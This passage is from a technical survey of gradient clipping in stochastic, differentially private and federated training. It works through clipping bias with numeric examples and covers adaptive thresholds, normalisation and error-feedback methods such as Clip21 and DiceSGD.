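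Clipping can also speed up training, because it allows a larger step size. In many networks the loss curves most sharply where the gradient is largest. Koloskova and colleagues model this by bounding the curvature by L₀ + L₁‖g‖, where g is the gradient and L₀ and L₁ are constants. They cite measurements on a recurrent network in which the curvature late in training could be 1,000 times smaller than at the start. Without clipping, the step size has to be small enough for the sharpest region. Clipping at threshold C shortens the steps there, so a step size of 1/(9(L₀ + CL₁)) is safe everywhere.

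Some optimisers use only the gradient's direction, not its length. Gaponov and colleagues point out that clipping one exact gradient has no effect on these optimisers.

### Sampled gradients: a different resting point

With clipping, training on samples settles where the average clipped gradient is zero, which may not be where the average unclipped gradient is zero. The difference between the two averages is the clipping bias.

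*Understanding Gradient Clipping in Private SGD* (Chen, Wu and Hong, 2020) gives an example with two records, −3 and 3, and a model that is a single number x. The loss is ½(x + 3)² on the first record and ½(x − 3)² on the second. The gradients are x + 3 and x − 3, which average to x, so the average loss is lowest at x = 0.

With clipping at C = 1, the gradients at x = 2 change from 5 and −1 to 1 and −1, which cancel. The same happens everywhere from −2 to 2, because x + 3 is at least 1 there and x − 3 is at most −1. If training starts at x = 10 and uses both records at every step, x falls towards 2 and goes no further. If it draws one record at random each time, x wanders between −2 and 2 with no tendency to move towards 0. A smaller step size slows the wandering but does not create such a tendency.

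In this example the true optimum is at least one of the resting points, but in another example from the same paper it is not. The records are −3, −3 and 9, so the best value is their mean, 1. At x = 1 the gradients are 4, 4 and −8. With C = 1 they become 1, 1 and −1, whose average of 1/3 pushes x to the left. It comes to rest at −2.5, where the gradients are 0.5, 0.5 and −11.5, and clipping the last one to −1 makes them cancel. When C is small, clipping keeps only the direction of the gradient from a record far from x, so two records on one side outweigh one on the other, however far away it is. Clipped training then behaves more like a search for the median than for the mean.

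The two-record example also applies to distributed training. Suppose two hospitals train a single number together, and hospital A's patients average −3 while hospital B's average 3. Both are honest, and each computes an exact gradient on all of its own data, so there is no sampling noise. The server applies per-worker clipping with C = 1. For any x between −2 and 2, the clipped gradients are 1 and −1, which cancel, so the model doesn't move. If a third hospital joins with the same data as A, the model moves to −2.5, although the mean of the three hospitals' averages is −1. The server clips both honest and exaggerated gradients because it has no way to distinguish a hospital whose patients really are different from one that is exaggerating.

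### How large the bias can be

Koloskova and colleagues use a similar example to find out how large the bias can get. The loss is ½(x + a)² with probability p and ½x² otherwise. With a = 10 and p = 0.1, the gradient is x + 10 one time in ten and x otherwise, so the average gradient is x + 1 and the optimum is −1. At the optimum, the gradient is 9 one time in ten and −1 otherwise, which averages to zero.

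Clipping shortens the rare gradient to C and leaves the common one unchanged. Training then settles where 0.9·x + 0.1·C = 0, so x ≈ −0.11·C.

| Threshold C | Where training settles | Length of the true gradient there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.11 | 0.89 |
| 5 | −0.56 | 0.44 |
| 9 | −1 | 0 |

Once C reaches 9, clipping no longer changes the rare gradient at the optimum, and the bias is gone. But knowing the gradient noise σ, the typical distance between a sampled gradient and the true one, is not enough to choose a threshold that removes the bias for every loss. In this example, σ is 10·√(0.1 × 0.9) = 3. If we make the rare gradient rarer and longer, with a = 18 and p ≈ 0.029, σ is still 3, but training with C = 9 settles at −0.26, where the true gradient is 0.25, instead of at the optimum, −0.51.

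Koloskova and colleagues turn this into two lower bounds. For any C up to 2σ, there is a loss on which clipped training rests only at points where the true gradient is at least σ/12 long. For larger C, there is a loss on which it is at least σ²/(6C) long. The second result, Theorem 3.2, is printed with the condition C ≤ 2σ, but this must be a misprint for C ≥ 2σ, because the proof sets a = 2C and needs σ²/a² ≤ 1/16, which means C ≥ 2σ. The printed condition would also make the bound grow without limit as C shrinks, but the paper proves that the gradient length always falls to the order of σ.

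That proof gives an upper bound that matches the lower ones. Over T steps, the smallest expected gradient length is at most of the order of the sum of four terms:

| Term | Cause | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| min(σ, σ²/C) | Clipping bias | Less gradient noise, or a C larger than σ |
| σ√(η(L₀ + CL₁)) | Random differences between samples | A smaller step size |
| √(F₀/(ηT)) | Ordinary progress of training | More steps or a larger step size |
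| F₀/(ηTC) | Short clipped steps | More steps, a larger step size or a larger C |

Ordinary SGD has no bias term. It can get arbitrarily close to a flat point by using a smaller step size for longer, which shrinks the sampling term and keeps the other terms small. Clipped SGD stops improving once it reaches the level of the bias. Koloskova and colleagues found that smaller steps kept improving ordinary SGD but not clipped SGD in two experiments, one on a simple quadratic loss with noise skewed to one side and one on logistic regression using single examples.

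The bias has the form σ²/C because a large threshold rarely takes effect. If the true gradient is shorter than C/2, clipping affects a sampled gradient only when it lies more than C/2 from the true one. By Markov's inequality, this happens with probability at most 4σ²/C², or at most 4% at C = 10σ. Clipping shortens the affected samples by a length of order C, and multiplying this length by the probability gives a bias of order σ²/C.

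When C is smaller than σ, the average clipped step still goes downhill if the true gradient is longer than 6σ. At least eight in nine sample gradients then lie within 3σ of the true gradient, so they point roughly the same way even after clipping shortens them. When the true gradient is shorter than 6σ, the samples may point in many directions, and the average step is no longer guaranteed to go downhill.

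Many earlier analyses found no bias because they assumed that every sampled gradient is within σ of the true one. A clipping threshold C above σ then leaves every sampled gradient unchanged at points where the true gradient is zero. But a single outlier in the data can make this σ very large. Koloskova and colleagues assume only that the average squared distance between the sampled and true gradients is at most σ².

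### Batches and privacy noise

Koloskova and colleagues extend their bound to DP-SGD, and Vatan Khah, Chezhegov and colleagues (2025), in *Differentially Private Clipped-SGD*, restate the result for a batch of one. If B is the batch size, s is the standard deviation of the noise on each entry of the average, d is the number of parameters and L is the largest curvature, the bound is of the order of

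min(σ, σ²/C) + σ√(ηL/B) + √(F₀/(ηT)) + F₀/(ηTC) + s√(ηLd) + ηLd·s²/C

A larger batch reduces the sampling term but not the bias, because clipping happens before averaging. In an example from Gaponov and colleagues, the gradients are 4, −1 and −1, and clipping reverses the sign of their average. The batch already contains all the data, so enlarging it cannot help.

Whole-batch clipping introduces less bias than per-example clipping because averaging B gradients reduces the noise to σ/√B. The same theorem then gives a bias of the order of min(σ/√B, σ²/(BC)). With σ = 3, C = 5 and B = 100, this is about 0.02, compared with 1.8 for per-example clipping. Some bias remains because clipping shortens some batches' gradients more than others, so the average over many steps can still point the wrong way.

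The two terms with s come from the privacy noise. Since s = zC/B for a noise multiplier z, both terms are proportional to C. When C is above σ, doubling it halves the bias but doubles the effect of the noise, so the threshold in a private run has to balance the two. The noise can be large even when the noise in each entry is small. With a million parameters, z = 1, C = 1 and B = 1,000, each entry gets noise of only 0.001, but the whole noise vector has a length of about 1, which is the maximum length of the average clipped gradient.

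### Why symmetric noise does less harm

The lower bounds describe the worst loss for a given amount of noise. Practitioners often set the threshold so low that clipping shortens almost every gradient, and the models still learn. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the noise.

Gradient noise is symmetric if a deviation ξ from the true gradient is as likely as the opposite deviation, −ξ. At a minimum of the loss, where the true gradient is zero, a sampled gradient is then as likely as its opposite. Clipping preserves this symmetry, so the clipped gradients still average to zero and the minimum remains a stationary point for any clipping threshold C. In Koloskova and colleagues' example, a gradient of 9 at the optimum has no matching −9, and clipping makes the average nonzero.

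Away from a minimum, we can pair the samples g + ξ and g − ξ, where g is the true gradient. Let g = (1, 0), ξ = (3, 4) and C = 1. Clipping turns the samples (4, 4) and (−2, −4) into (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.45, −0.89). Their average is (0.13, −0.09), which still has a positive component along g. For every such pair, this component is positive or zero. If one sample points against g, the other is longer, so clipping shortens the longer sample at least as much. But the longer sample is also at least as closely aligned with g as the shorter one is with −g, so after clipping its component along g is at least as large as the opposing one.

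A positive component is not guaranteed to be large, and it can even be zero. Chen and colleagues prove that the average clipped gradient has a component along g of at least

min(‖g‖, ¾C) × P(‖ξ‖ < C/4)

where P(‖ξ‖ < C/4) is the probability that a sample's noise is shorter than a quarter of the threshold. Their own two-record example shows why this factor matters. Its noise is always 3 or −3, which is perfectly symmetric, yet training stalls between −2 and 2. With C = 1, no sample has noise below 0.25, so the guarantee is zero. Symmetry therefore keeps clipping from turning the average step uphill, but it does not by itself ensure progress.

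The stall is less likely in a model with many parameters. If g = (1, 0) and the noise is (0, 10) or (0, −10), at right angles to g, then clipping with C = 1 gives the samples (0.0995, 0.995) and (0.0995, −0.995). Their average is (0.0995, 0), which points in the same direction as g but is about a tenth as long. If symmetric noise spreads evenly over millions of directions, nearly all of it is at right angles to g, so clipping mainly shortens the average step, and a larger step size can make up for that.

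For noise that isn't symmetric, Chen and colleagues bound the bias by the distance between the noise's distribution and a symmetric one. They measure this distance by how much the clipped gradients' component along g changes when one distribution replaces the other. For DP-SGD on N examples, the resulting bound is of the order of C√(d·ln(1/δ))/(Nε) plus this distance. The first term matches the rate from earlier analyses, which assumed that gradients never exceed a known length. If the noise is close to symmetric and often small enough compared with C, clipping worsens the bound by only a constant factor.

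Asymmetry can also help. If large deviations tend to lie in the direction of g, the average still points that way after clipping. Or suppose the model already classifies most examples well, and their gradients scatter symmetrically around zero. Their clipped gradients cancel, so the step comes from the remaining examples, which the model still gets wrong.

Chen and colleagues looked for symmetry in the per-example gradients of two small image classifiers trained with DP-SGD, one on MNIST and one on CIFAR-10, both with C = 1 and z = 1.1. They projected the gradients onto random planes. Before training, the projected points were lopsided on both datasets. They became more symmetric during training, and on MNIST all eight projections looked roughly symmetric after nine passes through the data. The angles between the per-example gradients and the true gradient were also spread about evenly on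 either side of a right angle. Many per-example gradients therefore pointed against the true gradient, so an analysis cannot assume that they all point in similar directions.

These pictures are weak evidence that the distribution is symmetric. Eight projections can miss an asymmetry that others would show, and random projections of high-dimensional data tend to look like round, bell-shaped clouds whatever the original shape. Chen and colleagues note that other kinds of network may differ, since a threshold near 1 worked well for their image classifiers but McMahan and colleagues had found about 10 best for recurrent language models. Chen and colleagues also show that adding noise before clipping makes the distribution more symmetric and reduces the bias.

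Training can avoid the bias if the noise is symmetric or if it fades as training succeeds. When a model has enough parameters to fit every example, some setting of those parameters makes every example's gradient zero, which leaves nothing to clip. *Avoiding Bias in Clipped SGD for Overparameterized Models under Generalized Smoothness* (2026) analyses noise with one part that shrinks along with the true gradient and another, σ, that does not. If the batch size B is large enough to control the shrinking part, clipped steps make reliable progress until the length of the true gradient falls to about 8.5σ/√B. If σ is zero, there is no such limit.

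### Heavy-tailed noise

The rates above assume that the squared distance between sampled and true gradients has a finite average. This assumption is doubtful in some training runs, especially on text, because extreme gradients are common. Researchers then assume only that the average of the distance raised to some power α between 1 and 2 is finite. Setting α = 2 gives the original assumption, and smaller values allow more extreme gradients.

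Vatan Khah and colleagues cite earlier proofs that ordinary SGD can need far more steps to make a failed run very unlikely, while clipped SGD needs only slightly more. But to reach the exact optimum, those proofs use a clipping threshold that grows with the planned number of steps T, roughly as σT^(1/α). Privacy noise has to grow with the threshold, so a private run that used this threshold would need more and more noise as T increased.

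Vatan Khah and colleagues analyse a fixed threshold of any size. Apart from logarithmic factors, the error after T steps falls as T^(−1/2), which is faster than the T^(−(α−1)/α) of a growing threshold. For α = 1.5, the growing threshold gives T^(−1/3), so reducing the error tenfold takes 1,000 times as many steps instead of 100 times. However, training with a fixed threshold reaches only a neighbourhood of the optimum, as it does under ordinary noise.

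The size of that neighbourhood depends on α, and a larger threshold shrinks it less when the tails are heavier (smaller α). For a convex loss with a threshold above 4LR, where R bounds the distance from the start to the optimum, the main part of the remaining error in the loss is of the order of Rσ^α/C^(α−1). Quadrupling the threshold reduces this part by 75% when α = 2, by 50% when α = 1.5, and by about 13% when α = 1.1. When Vatan Khah and colleagues add privacy noise, a second neighbourhood appears whose size grows with C, and the best threshold again balances the two.

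*Robust and Fast Training via Per-Sample Clipping* (2026) clips each example at a threshold that grows with a power of its position in the batch. Larger batches therefore include looser thresholds, and the average bias falls as the batch grows, which cannot happen with one fixed threshold. For private training, the noise would have to be scaled to the loosest threshold.

### Clipping in federated averaging

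In federated averaging, workers can clip their gradients at every local step or clip their net change at the end of the round. *An Improved Analysis of Per-Sample and Per-Update Clipping in Federated Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) compares the two. Clipping at every local step is per-example clipping if each local batch holds one example, and clipping at the end of the round is per-worker clipping.

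Data heterogeneity enters their analysis as a number ζ, the typical distance between one worker's true gradient and the average over all workers. With clipping at every local step, the gradient length falls only to the order of

min(σ + ζ, (σ² + ζ²)/C)

and Li and colleagues give examples in which it falls no further. Differences between workers thus have the same effect as noise between samples, as with the two hospitals. However, a worker can reduce σ by using larger batches, and no batch size reduces ζ.

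Per-worker clipping can reach any accuracy, whatever C is, if the local step size is small enough. At x = 2, the two hospitals' gradients are 5 and −1. If each takes one local step of size 1, the changes are −5 and 1. Clipping to C = 1 turns these into −1 and 1, which average to 0, so the model doesn't move. If the local step size is 0.1, the changes are −0.5 and 0.1, and neither is clipped. Their average is −0.2, so the model moves towards 0. The server can multiply this average by a larger step size of its own to regain some speed.

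In effect, a local step size of 0.1 raises the threshold on the gradient from 1 to 10. Li and colleagues show that with a single local step, the two kinds of clipping are the same algorithm with different thresholds. Small local steps therefore don't improve the trade-off between privacy and accuracy, because the noise must still match C while the changes it hides are ten times smaller. Li and colleagues reach the same conclusion about per-worker clipping.

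Their image-classification experiments measured how many rounds training needed to bring the gradient length down to 0.18. In the hardest setting, each worker had images of only one class. With one local step per round, training took about 30 rounds without clipping. Clipping at every local step raised this to 61 rounds with C = 3 and 407 with C = 2.12, and with C = 1.5 training never reached 0.18. Training with per-worker clipping always reached 0.18, but with the smallest threshold it took 163 rounds with one local step and 802 with seven, compared with 29 and 34 without clipping. When each worker had five classes, clipping at every local step with C = 1.5 took 52 rounds with one local step and 7 rounds with seven local steps, compared with 30 and 6 without clipping.

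### Losing a guarantee about the final model

Besides biasing where training comes to rest, clipping can affect whether training moves steadily towards a resting point. For a smooth convex loss, a small enough step of ordinary gradient descent never takes the parameters further from a minimum. This follows from monotonicity, which means that as the parameters move in any direction, the gradient's component along that direction never decreases. Averages of monotone gradients are also monotone.

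*Dangerous Liaisons of Convex Learning and Non-Affine Aggregation* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for models with more than one parameter, the only aggregation rules that preserve monotonicity for every set of convex losses are weighted sums with non-negative weights, possibly plus a constant vector. Clipping each gradient before averaging is not such a rule, so for some convex losses, resting points and starting points, a clipped step moves the parameters further from the resting point, however small the step is.

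We can use their method to build an example in which two workers share the parameters (u, v). Worker 1 has the loss ½(u + v)² + 2u and worker 2 has the loss −2u, so the average loss is ¼(u + v)², which has a minimum at (0, 0). Clipped gradient descent with C = 1 stays at this point, because the workers' gradients there, (2, 0) and (−2, 0), still cancel after clipping. At (1, 0) the gradients are (3, 1) and (−2, 0). Their plain average is (0.5, 0.5), and a small step against it moves the parameters closer to (0, 0). After clipping, the gradients are about (0.95, 0.32) and (−1, 0), and their average is about (−0.03, 0.16). A step against this average increases u and makes v negative, so it moves the parameters farther from (0, 0) for any step size.

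The loss still falls in this example if the step is small, because u + v shrinks and every point with u + v = 0 is a minimum. But the standard proof that a run's final parameters converge no longer works. Guarantees for the average of all the parameters visited during a run can still hold, but people usually deploy the final ones. Boudou and colleagues emphasise that this problem is separate from bias and noise, and that smaller steps or less noisy gradients do not fix it. The problem also weakens a common argument that training generalises to new data. That argument relies on two runs staying close when their datasets differ in one record, but with a non-affine rule, even steps that use identical data can push the runs apart.

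The theorem shows that such losses exist, not that they are common, and Boudou and colleagues identify cases where it does not apply. Clipping one exact gradient as a whole is safe, consistent with the result for exact gradients above. Per-example clipping is also safe in generalised linear models such as logistic regression, because each example's gradient always points along its input vector and clipping amounts to training on a modified loss that is still convex.

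## Choosing the threshold and correcting the bias

In private training, the threshold C must balance clipping bias against privacy noise, because raising C reduces the bias but increases the noise. Some methods set C automatically, and others try to remove the bias so that a small C does no harm.

### The trade-off in numbers

With a million parameters, a batch of 1,000 examples and z = 1, the noise on the averaged gradient has length about C, which is also the maximum length of the average. If the clipped gradients partly cancel and their average has length 0.1C, the noise is about ten times longer than the average, whatever C is.

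Training can still work because the noise points in a random direction. Its component along the average gradient is only about C/1000, a hundredth of the gradient's length. In the other 999,999 directions, the noise pushes the parameters slightly off course, and the curvature of the loss turns each push into a small increase in the loss. This increase grows with the square of the step size, while progress grows only in proportion to it. Small steps therefore limit the harm from noise, but they also make training longer, which requires a larger z.

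We can compare bias and noise by putting numbers into Koloskova and colleagues' bound for DP-SGD. Let σ = 3, and let the step size multiplied by the largest curvature be 0.01. Leaving out constant factors and the terms for training time, the bound gives these contributions to the remaining gradient length:

| Threshold C | Bias | Noise, batch of 1,000 | Total | Noise, batch of 10,000 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
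| 1 | 3 | 0.11 | 3.11 | 0.01 | 3.01 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.33 | 3.33 | 0.03 | 3.03 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.99 | 1.99 | 0.09 | 1.09 |
| 30 | 0.3 | 3.3 | 3.6 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

With 1,000 examples per batch, the best threshold is about 9. With 10,000, it is about 30, and the total falls from 2 to 0.6. Both batches use z = 1, which gives the same ε only if the dataset grows along with the batch.

### When a smaller threshold stops helping

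Thresholds much smaller than this table suggests often work best in practice. The table is based on the worst kind of gradient noise, and noise that is close to symmetric causes less bias. *Automatic Clipping* (Bu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) notes that the best private results for the language models GPT-2 and RoBERTa came from C = 0.1.

Lowering C below the length of the shortest gradient does not reduce the noise relative to the signal. The four hospitals' gradients have lengths of 2.45, 6.63, 1.41 and 4.58. Once C is below 1.41, clipping shortens all four to exactly C, so their sum is C times a sum of four unit vectors. The noise is also proportional to C, so halving C halves both the signal and the noise, which has the same effect as halving the step size.

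In a text-generation experiment with GPT-2, Bu and colleagues found that clipping shortened every per-example gradient at every step. In three classification tasks, it shortened about 20% to 60% of them. When clipping shortens every gradient, the threshold C and the step size affect plain SGD only through their product. Optimisers such as Adam divide each entry of a step by a running measure of that entry's recent size, so C cancels out.

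A poor choice of the clipping threshold C can ruin a training run. In results that Bu and colleagues reproduced, a private ResNet-18 reached 45% accuracy on ImageNet with the best threshold, 31% with twice that threshold and 0.1% with four times. Finding the best threshold requires training many models, usually with several step sizes at each threshold. If those trial runs use the private data, they also add to the privacy loss.

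### Letting the threshold follow the updates

Andrew, Thakkar and colleagues (2019), in *Differentially Private Learning with Adaptive Clipping*, adjust C during training so that a chosen share γ of the updates, such as half, fall within it. They designed the method for DP-FedAvg. Each client sends its clipped update and one extra bit, which records whether the update was already within C. The server adds noise to the count of these bits, divides by the expected number of clients to get a fraction b, and updates the threshold:

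C ← C · exp(−0.2(b − γ))

With γ = 0.5, C shrinks by 6% after a round in which 80% of the updates were within it. If none were, C grows by about 10%, which is a tenfold increase over 23 such rounds. The rule multiplies C, so it works at any scale. This matters because typical update lengths in the six test tasks ranged from 0.22 to 135. C starts at 0.1 because starting too high would add a lot of noise before C could come down.

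The extra bit uses very little of the privacy budget. If clients send +½ or −½ instead of 1 or 0, adding or removing one client changes the sum by only ½. For 100 clients per round, Andrew and colleagues add noise with standard deviation 5 to the sum, which gives a noise multiplier of 10. Two releases with multipliers z₁ and z₂ use as much of the budget as one release with multiplier z, where 1/z² = 1/z₁² + 1/z₂². To keep z = 1 overall, the updates need z₁ = 1/√0.99 ≈ 1.005, or 0.5% more noise. With 1,000 clients and proportionally more noise on the sum, the increase would be about 0.005%.

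Andrew and colleagues compared clipping at the median with the best of five fixed thresholds, chosen after the fact. The median did about as well on five of the six tasks. On the sixth, a Stack Overflow task, the median scored 51.5 and the best fixed threshold scored 56.1, because that task did best with very aggressive clipping. These tests used 100 clients per round and a z of at most 0.1, which is too little noise for a strong guarantee. Andrew and colleagues argue that the results would hold if clients and noise grew together. They calculate that, for the Stack Overflow tasks with a population of a million, 8,550 clients per round and z = 0.855 would give ε = 5 while keeping the noise on the average the same.

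Google has since used the method on its phone keyboard. According to *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023), adaptive clipping failed on a German next-word model, which made no progress in the first 1,000 rounds. Another run started with a small threshold to avoid heavy early noise, and its accuracy eventually caught up. The median length then settled, so the developers could fix C at 5. Used this way, the method replaces the search for C, but training still uses a fixed threshold.

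Clipping at a quantile does not remove the bias. In the earlier example, where the gradient is x + 10 one time in ten and x otherwise, the optimum is −1. Clipping at the median length sets C = |x|, the length of the common gradient. As x approaches 0, C shrinks to 0, and the rare gradient loses its influence. Training settles at 0, slightly farther from the optimum than the −0.11 reached with a fixed C = 1.

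Shulgin and Richtárik (2024), in *On the Convergence of DP-SGD with Adaptive Clipping*, prove that this problem is general. If clipping shortens a fixed fraction h of the gradients, their bound on the gradient length never falls below the order of σ√h, however small the steps are. The bias disappears if h shrinks during training. In their schedule, h falls as t^(−1/3) and the step size as t^(−2/3) at step t. The squared gradient length then falls as T^(−1/3) over T steps, compared with T^(−1/2) for ordinary SGD, so reducing it tenfold takes 1,000 times as many steps instead of 100 times.

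Their analysis assumes that the server knows the exact quantile, but a server working with phones has only an estimate. *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning* (2026) still lists that gap and the remaining bias as open problems. In *An Adaptive Gradient Clipping and Noise Injection Mechanism*, Wei, Jammine and Nait-Abdesselam (2026) let each client set a threshold for every layer from the median length of its own per-example gradients. They tested this on a single regression task. A median computed from private data can leak information through the scale of the noise, so it needs protection, as the counts do in Andrew and colleagues' method.

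### Normalising every gradient

If a small threshold shortens almost every gradient anyway, training can do without C. Bu and colleagues replace clipping with

g ← g / (‖g‖ + r)

where r is a small constant, 0.01 by default. The result is always shorter than 1, so the sensitivity is 1 and the usual privacy accounting applies. They call this automatic clipping. Only the step size remains to be tuned, which cut the cost of their search by a factor of about five.

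With r = 0, every normalised gradient would have length 1, and training could stall. *Smoothed Normalization for Efficient Distributed Private Optimization* (Shulgin, Khirirat and Richtárik, 2025) shows this with the records −3 and 3. The normalised gradients are 1 and −1 everywhere between −3 and 3, so they cancel and training stalls, whereas clipping at C = 1 stalls it only between −2 and 2. With r = 0.01, the gradients at x = 2 change from 5 and −1 to 0.998 and −0.990. Their average, 0.004, has the right sign but is about 500 times smaller than the true average of 2.

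A positive r lets training escape the stall, but it does not remove the bias. For the records −3, −3 and 9, whose mean is 1, training settles at −2.5 with clipping at C = 1 and at −2.99 with normalisation at r = 0.01. With r = 100, it settles at about 0.9, because the rule then divides every gradient by nearly the same number. But this also makes the gradients about 100 times shorter while the noise stays the same, so, as with a large C, the noise is large relative to the gradients.

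Bu and colleagues prove that the gradient length falls to zero at the same rate as in ordinary SGD, T^(−1/4), if r is positive and the gradient noise is symmetric. Both examples above are consistent with this. In the first, the noise is symmetric and training reaches the optimum, though slowly. The result doesn't apply to the second, because its noise is not symmetric.

Normalisation also changes how much each example counts. A gradient of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.91, and one of length 10 contributes a vector of length 0.999. Examples the model already fits well therefore count almost as much as those it gets badly wrong. *Differentially Private Learning with Per-Sample Adaptive Clipping* (2022) criticises this weighting and proposes a scaling factor that does not keep rising as gradients get shorter.

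In Bu and colleagues' experiments, on models as large as a 774-million-parameter GPT-2, automatic clipping roughly matched tuned clipping. At ε = 3, switching from tuned to automatic clipping raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 91.86% to 92.32% on judging the sentiment of a sentence, but lowered it from 87.42% to 86.91% on judging whether a sentence answers a question. The main gain is having one fewer setting to tune.

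### Returning what clipping removed

Error feedback keeps track of the part of the gradient that clipping cut off and returns it in later rounds. Khirirat, Horváth and colleagues (2023), in *Clip21*, designed such a method for distributed training. Each worker i keeps a vector vᵢ that estimates its own gradient gᵢ. In each round:

1. The worker computes gᵢ and sends clip(gᵢ − vᵢ).
2. The worker adds the clipped difference to vᵢ.
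3. The server adds the average of these differences to its own vector v, which therefore equals the average of all the vᵢ, and moves the parameters against v.

Plain clipping at C = 1 stalls at x = 2, where the two hospitals' gradients are 5 and −1. In Clip21, hospital A's estimate rises from 0 to 5 in steps of 1, while hospital B's reaches −1 in the first round and stays there. If x hardly moves in the meantime, the average of the two estimates is 0 after the first round and then rises by 0.5 per round to 2, the true gradient. Clipping limits how fast the estimates change but not how large they can become. Once every estimate is within C of its gradient, clipping has no further effect.

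Khirirat and colleagues prove that with exact gradients the squared gradient length falls as 1/T, the same rate as for unclipped gradient descent. The proof assumes smooth losses but does not limit how much the workers' data differ.

With sampled gradients the method can fail, because the differences between successive samples never become small. Suppose a single worker draws the gradient x + 10 one time in ten and x otherwise, with C = 1 and a tiny step size. Its vector v usually equals x. A rare sample raises v by 1, and the next common sample lowers it by 1. On average v is x + 0.125, so training settles at −0.125 instead of the minimum at −1. Plain clipping settles at about the same point. More workers with the same data would smooth out the jumps but would not change the average.

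Islamov, Horváth and colleagues (2025), in *Double Momentum and Error Feedback for Clipping with Fast Rates*, prove that when C is below about half of σ, there is a smooth convex loss on which even an idealised version of Clip21, which uses the exact gradient as its estimate, fails to make the gradient small, however long training runs. In their simulation, Clip21 started close to the solution and moved away from it, and adding workers did not prevent this.

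Their own method, Clip21-SGD2M, adds two kinds of momentum. Each worker keeps a running average of its sampled gradients,

uᵢ ← (1 − β)uᵢ + β · (new sampled gradient)

and sends clip(uᵢ − vᵢ) plus privacy noise. It then adds b · clip(uᵢ − vᵢ), without the noise, to vᵢ, and the server adds b times the average message to v.

The first momentum reduces the sampling noise enough for clipping to stop. With β = 0.01, the noise in uᵢ is about 7% of σ. For σ = 3 that is 0.21, so the differences can stay below C = 1 even though single samples often deviate by much more.

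The factor b limits how much privacy noise builds up in v. The server adds new noise to v in every round and never removes it, because the workers leave the noise out of their own vectors. If each worker adds noise of standard deviation s to each entry, then after t rounds the accumulated noise in each entry of v has standard deviation b·s·√(t/n), where n is the number of workers. With 100 workers and 10,000 rounds, this is 10·s for b = 1 and 0.1·s for b = 0.01. But a smaller b makes v follow the gradients more slowly.

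With sampled gradients and no privacy noise, the squared gradient length falls as 1/√(nT), the best possible rate. Islamov and colleagues assume smooth losses and sampling noise whose extreme values are exponentially rare, so their proof doesn't cover heavy-tailed noise. They assume no bound on the gradients or on data heterogeneity.

Their guarantee under local privacy is much weaker. Apart from logarithmic factors, the bound on the squared gradient length is at least of the order of L·F₀·√d/(√n·ε), where L is the largest curvature, F₀ is the initial excess loss and d is the number of parameters. Smoothness alone already limits the squared gradient length at the start to 2L·F₀. With a million parameters, 100 workers and ε close to 1, the factor √d/(√n·ε) is about 100, so the bound is looser than the one that holds before any training. The factor falls below 1 only with more than a million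 workers. The best earlier bound has the same form, so the weakness is not particular to this method.

In tests with privacy noise, Clip21-SGD2M slightly outperformed ordinary clipping on one small network and matched it on another. Both networks were trained on MNIST, split among 25 workers, with ε between 3 and 27. The privacy guarantee was weak because δ was 10⁻³, which is larger than one over the roughly 2,400 images each worker held. In tests on CIFAR-10 without privacy noise, Clip21-SGD2M kept its accuracy as C shrank, while ordinary clipping steadily lost accuracy. *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (Islamov, Malinovsky and colleagues, 2026) combines the method with robust aggregation against adversarial workers.

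Shulgin and colleagues use the same kind of stored estimate but normalise the difference instead of clipping it:

vᵢ ← vᵢ + b · (gᵢ − vᵢ)/(‖gᵢ − vᵢ‖ + r)

Shulgin and colleagues prove that α-NormEC converges with privacy noise, without assuming a limit on the gradients or the heterogeneity, but each worker must compute its exact gradient in every round. Islamov and colleagues note that the guarantee depends on a careful choice of the starting vectors and that the method can fail with sampled gradients. Shulgin and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 with the small image classifier ResNet-20.

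### The stored remainder is private too

Error feedback conflicts with the sampling argument that lets DP-SGD use less noise. The worker's stored vectors carry a record's influence forward, so every later message can depend on that record, even when the batch leaves it out. Each message in Clip21-SGD2M is still private, because clipping limits its length before the worker adds noise, but the noise has to protect every record in every round. With a sampling probability of 0.01, DP-SGD could use about 100 times less noise.

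Islamov and colleagues describe combining the benefit of sampling with convergence guarantees that don't require bounded gradients as an open problem. Server momentum avoids this difficulty and causes no additional privacy loss, because the server computes it from averages that already contain noise. Andrew and colleagues use this kind of momentum.

Zhang, Bu and colleagues (2023), in *Differentially Private SGD Without Clipping Bias*, keep the remainder secret instead. Their algorithm, DiceSGD, stores a vector e that starts at zero. In each step it computes

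v = (average of the gradients clipped to C₁) + clip(e, C₂)

and moves the parameters against v plus noise. It then adds to e the average of the unclipped gradients minus v. It publishes the parameters but never e.

For the records −3, −3 and 9, the gradients clipped to 1 average 1/3 at the optimum, x = 1. If e = −1/3 there, then v = 0 and the parameters don't change. The unclipped gradients average to zero, so e doesn't change either. The optimum is therefore a fixed point, which it is not under plain clipping. At any such fixed point, e has norm at most C₁, so the correction passes through unclipped if C₂ is at least C₁.

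The privacy analysis is harder. In a batch of B examples, one record changes the average of the clipped gradients by at most C₁/B, but it could change clip(e, C₂) by up to 2C₂ in every later step. With B = 1,000 and equal thresholds, the second change is up to 2,000 times as large as the first, and standard accounting would require proportionally more noise. Zhang and colleagues instead track how far apart e can be in two runs whose datasets differ in one record.

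Their noise scales with √(C₁² + 2·min(K², G′²)), where K must be at least B·C₂ and G′ is a constant from their convergence analysis. They describe the increase over DP-SGD as a constant factor. But if C₂ = C₁ and B = 1,000, the K² term alone would make the noise about 1,400 times DP-SGD's at threshold C₁, so the increase is modest only if G′ is small. The proof also assumes that the gradients have some finite bound, which DP-SGD does not require.

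Zhang and colleagues report that DiceSGD clearly outperforms ordinary clipping. They fine-tuned a small image model, pretrained on ImageNet, with ε = 2. On CIFAR-100, DiceSGD reached 86.3% accuracy, compared with 79.0% for ordinary clipping and 92.0% without privacy. They also fine-tuned GPT-2 to describe restaurants, with ε = 8. DiceSGD raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human-written texts, from 56.8 to 62.6. However, Bu and colleagues report 63.2 for ordinary clipping with GPT-2 on the same dataset at the same ε, so some of the gain may come from a poorly tuned baseline.

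### Momentum that corrects itself

Huang, Zhang and Ling, in *Differential Privacy in Distributed Learning*, a paper from the 2025 AISTATS conference, combine clipping with stochastic recursive momentum in a method called PriSMA. In its general form, recursive momentum updates a gradient estimate v by

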